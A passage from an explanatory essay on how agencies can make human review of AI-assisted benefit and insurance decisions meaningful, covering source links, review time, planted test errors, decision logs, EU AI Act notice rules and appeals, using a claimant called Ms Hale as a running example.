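This is a good argument for links to source material. If the summary of Ms Hale's file says that she "missed two appointments", the reviewer can open the clinic's letter and find the reason in seconds. But the evidence that links improve decisions is indirect. A link can also make an incorrect sentence look reliable to someone who does not open it, so the agency should test whether the linked passages support the summary's sentences. Reviewers still have to look elsewhere for facts that the summary omits.

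Reviewers need time to use the links, but the evidence for protecting that time is also indirect. The countdown made the pathologists rely more on the AI but did not make harmful switches more common. The risk score seemed to help more in cases that the Colorado teams discussed at length, but those may have been the harder cases.

Giving Ms Hale's reviewer 30 minutes for each claim instead of ten would add about 333 hours of work for every 1,000 claims. The extra time would help mainly against the weak form of automation bias, where a reviewer never reaches the contrary evidence. The agency would also have to stop rewarding speed, because a reviewer whose manager ranks him by the number of files he closes will probably still take ten minutes even when he is allowed 30.

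### Testing and recording what reviewers do

An agency can test its reviewers by planting recommendations it knows to be wrong and counting how many they correct. If they catch six out of 20, the agency can estimate that they catch 30% of errors like these, but with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. To work out how many people are wrongly treated, the agency also needs to know how many errors the AI makes. Reviewers who catch 30% of errors leave 35 uncorrected if the AI makes 50, as in the example, and 140 if it makes 200.

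Researchers already plant errors in experiments, such as the one in which radiologists received 12 wrong grades for mammograms. Planting them in real work is harder. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought it would be unethical to deliberately show child-protection screeners wrong scores, because a family could suffer. An agency can reduce that risk by using invented or closed cases and stopping the decisions before they take effect. The planted errors also have to resemble the AI's real ones, because reviewers may easily spot a recommendation to refuse benefits to a man in a coma but still miss a subtle mistake about how long someone can sit.

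Logs can identify cases that a reviewer could not have thought about, but they can't confirm that he thought about the others. The figure of 1.2 seconds per denial comes from Cigna's internal records, and similar records at Ms Hale's agency might show that nobody had opened the physiotherapist's report. But if managers judge reviewers by these records, some reviewers will learn to open every document and leave it on the screen without reading it.

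The logs that Article 26 requires may not contain this information, because they are the ones the AI system generates automatically, and these could record the score without recording what the reviewer read. The minimum retention period is also only six months. Van Terheyden's appeal against Cigna ended seven months after his blood test, so under a six-month rule the record of how the company handled his claim could have been deleted before he won. An agency should keep its logs at least until the time for appeals has passed.

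### Telling the affected person

Ms Hale knows facts that no reviewer can find in an incomplete file, such as why her return to work lasted only three weeks. Notice and appeal give her a chance to supply those facts. Article 26 requires the deployer to tell people that it is using a high-risk system, but not what the system concluded about them. Under Article 86, people can ask for an explanation of the system's role in many decisions that significantly affect them, but this helps only if they know enough to ask and have the energy to pursue it.

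Green objects that a right to human intervention after an automated decision puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed. Few of them may use it. At the 5% appeal rate that Cigna expected for its automated denials, only about two of the 35 people in the example would appeal.

An agency can reduce this burden by asking for corrections before it refuses a claim, as the Home Office could with its summaries. It can also use each successful appeal to check for similar errors in other cases. If Ms Hale wins because the system misread a brief return to work as recovery, the agency can search for claims with the same pattern and reopen them without waiting for those claimants to appeal.
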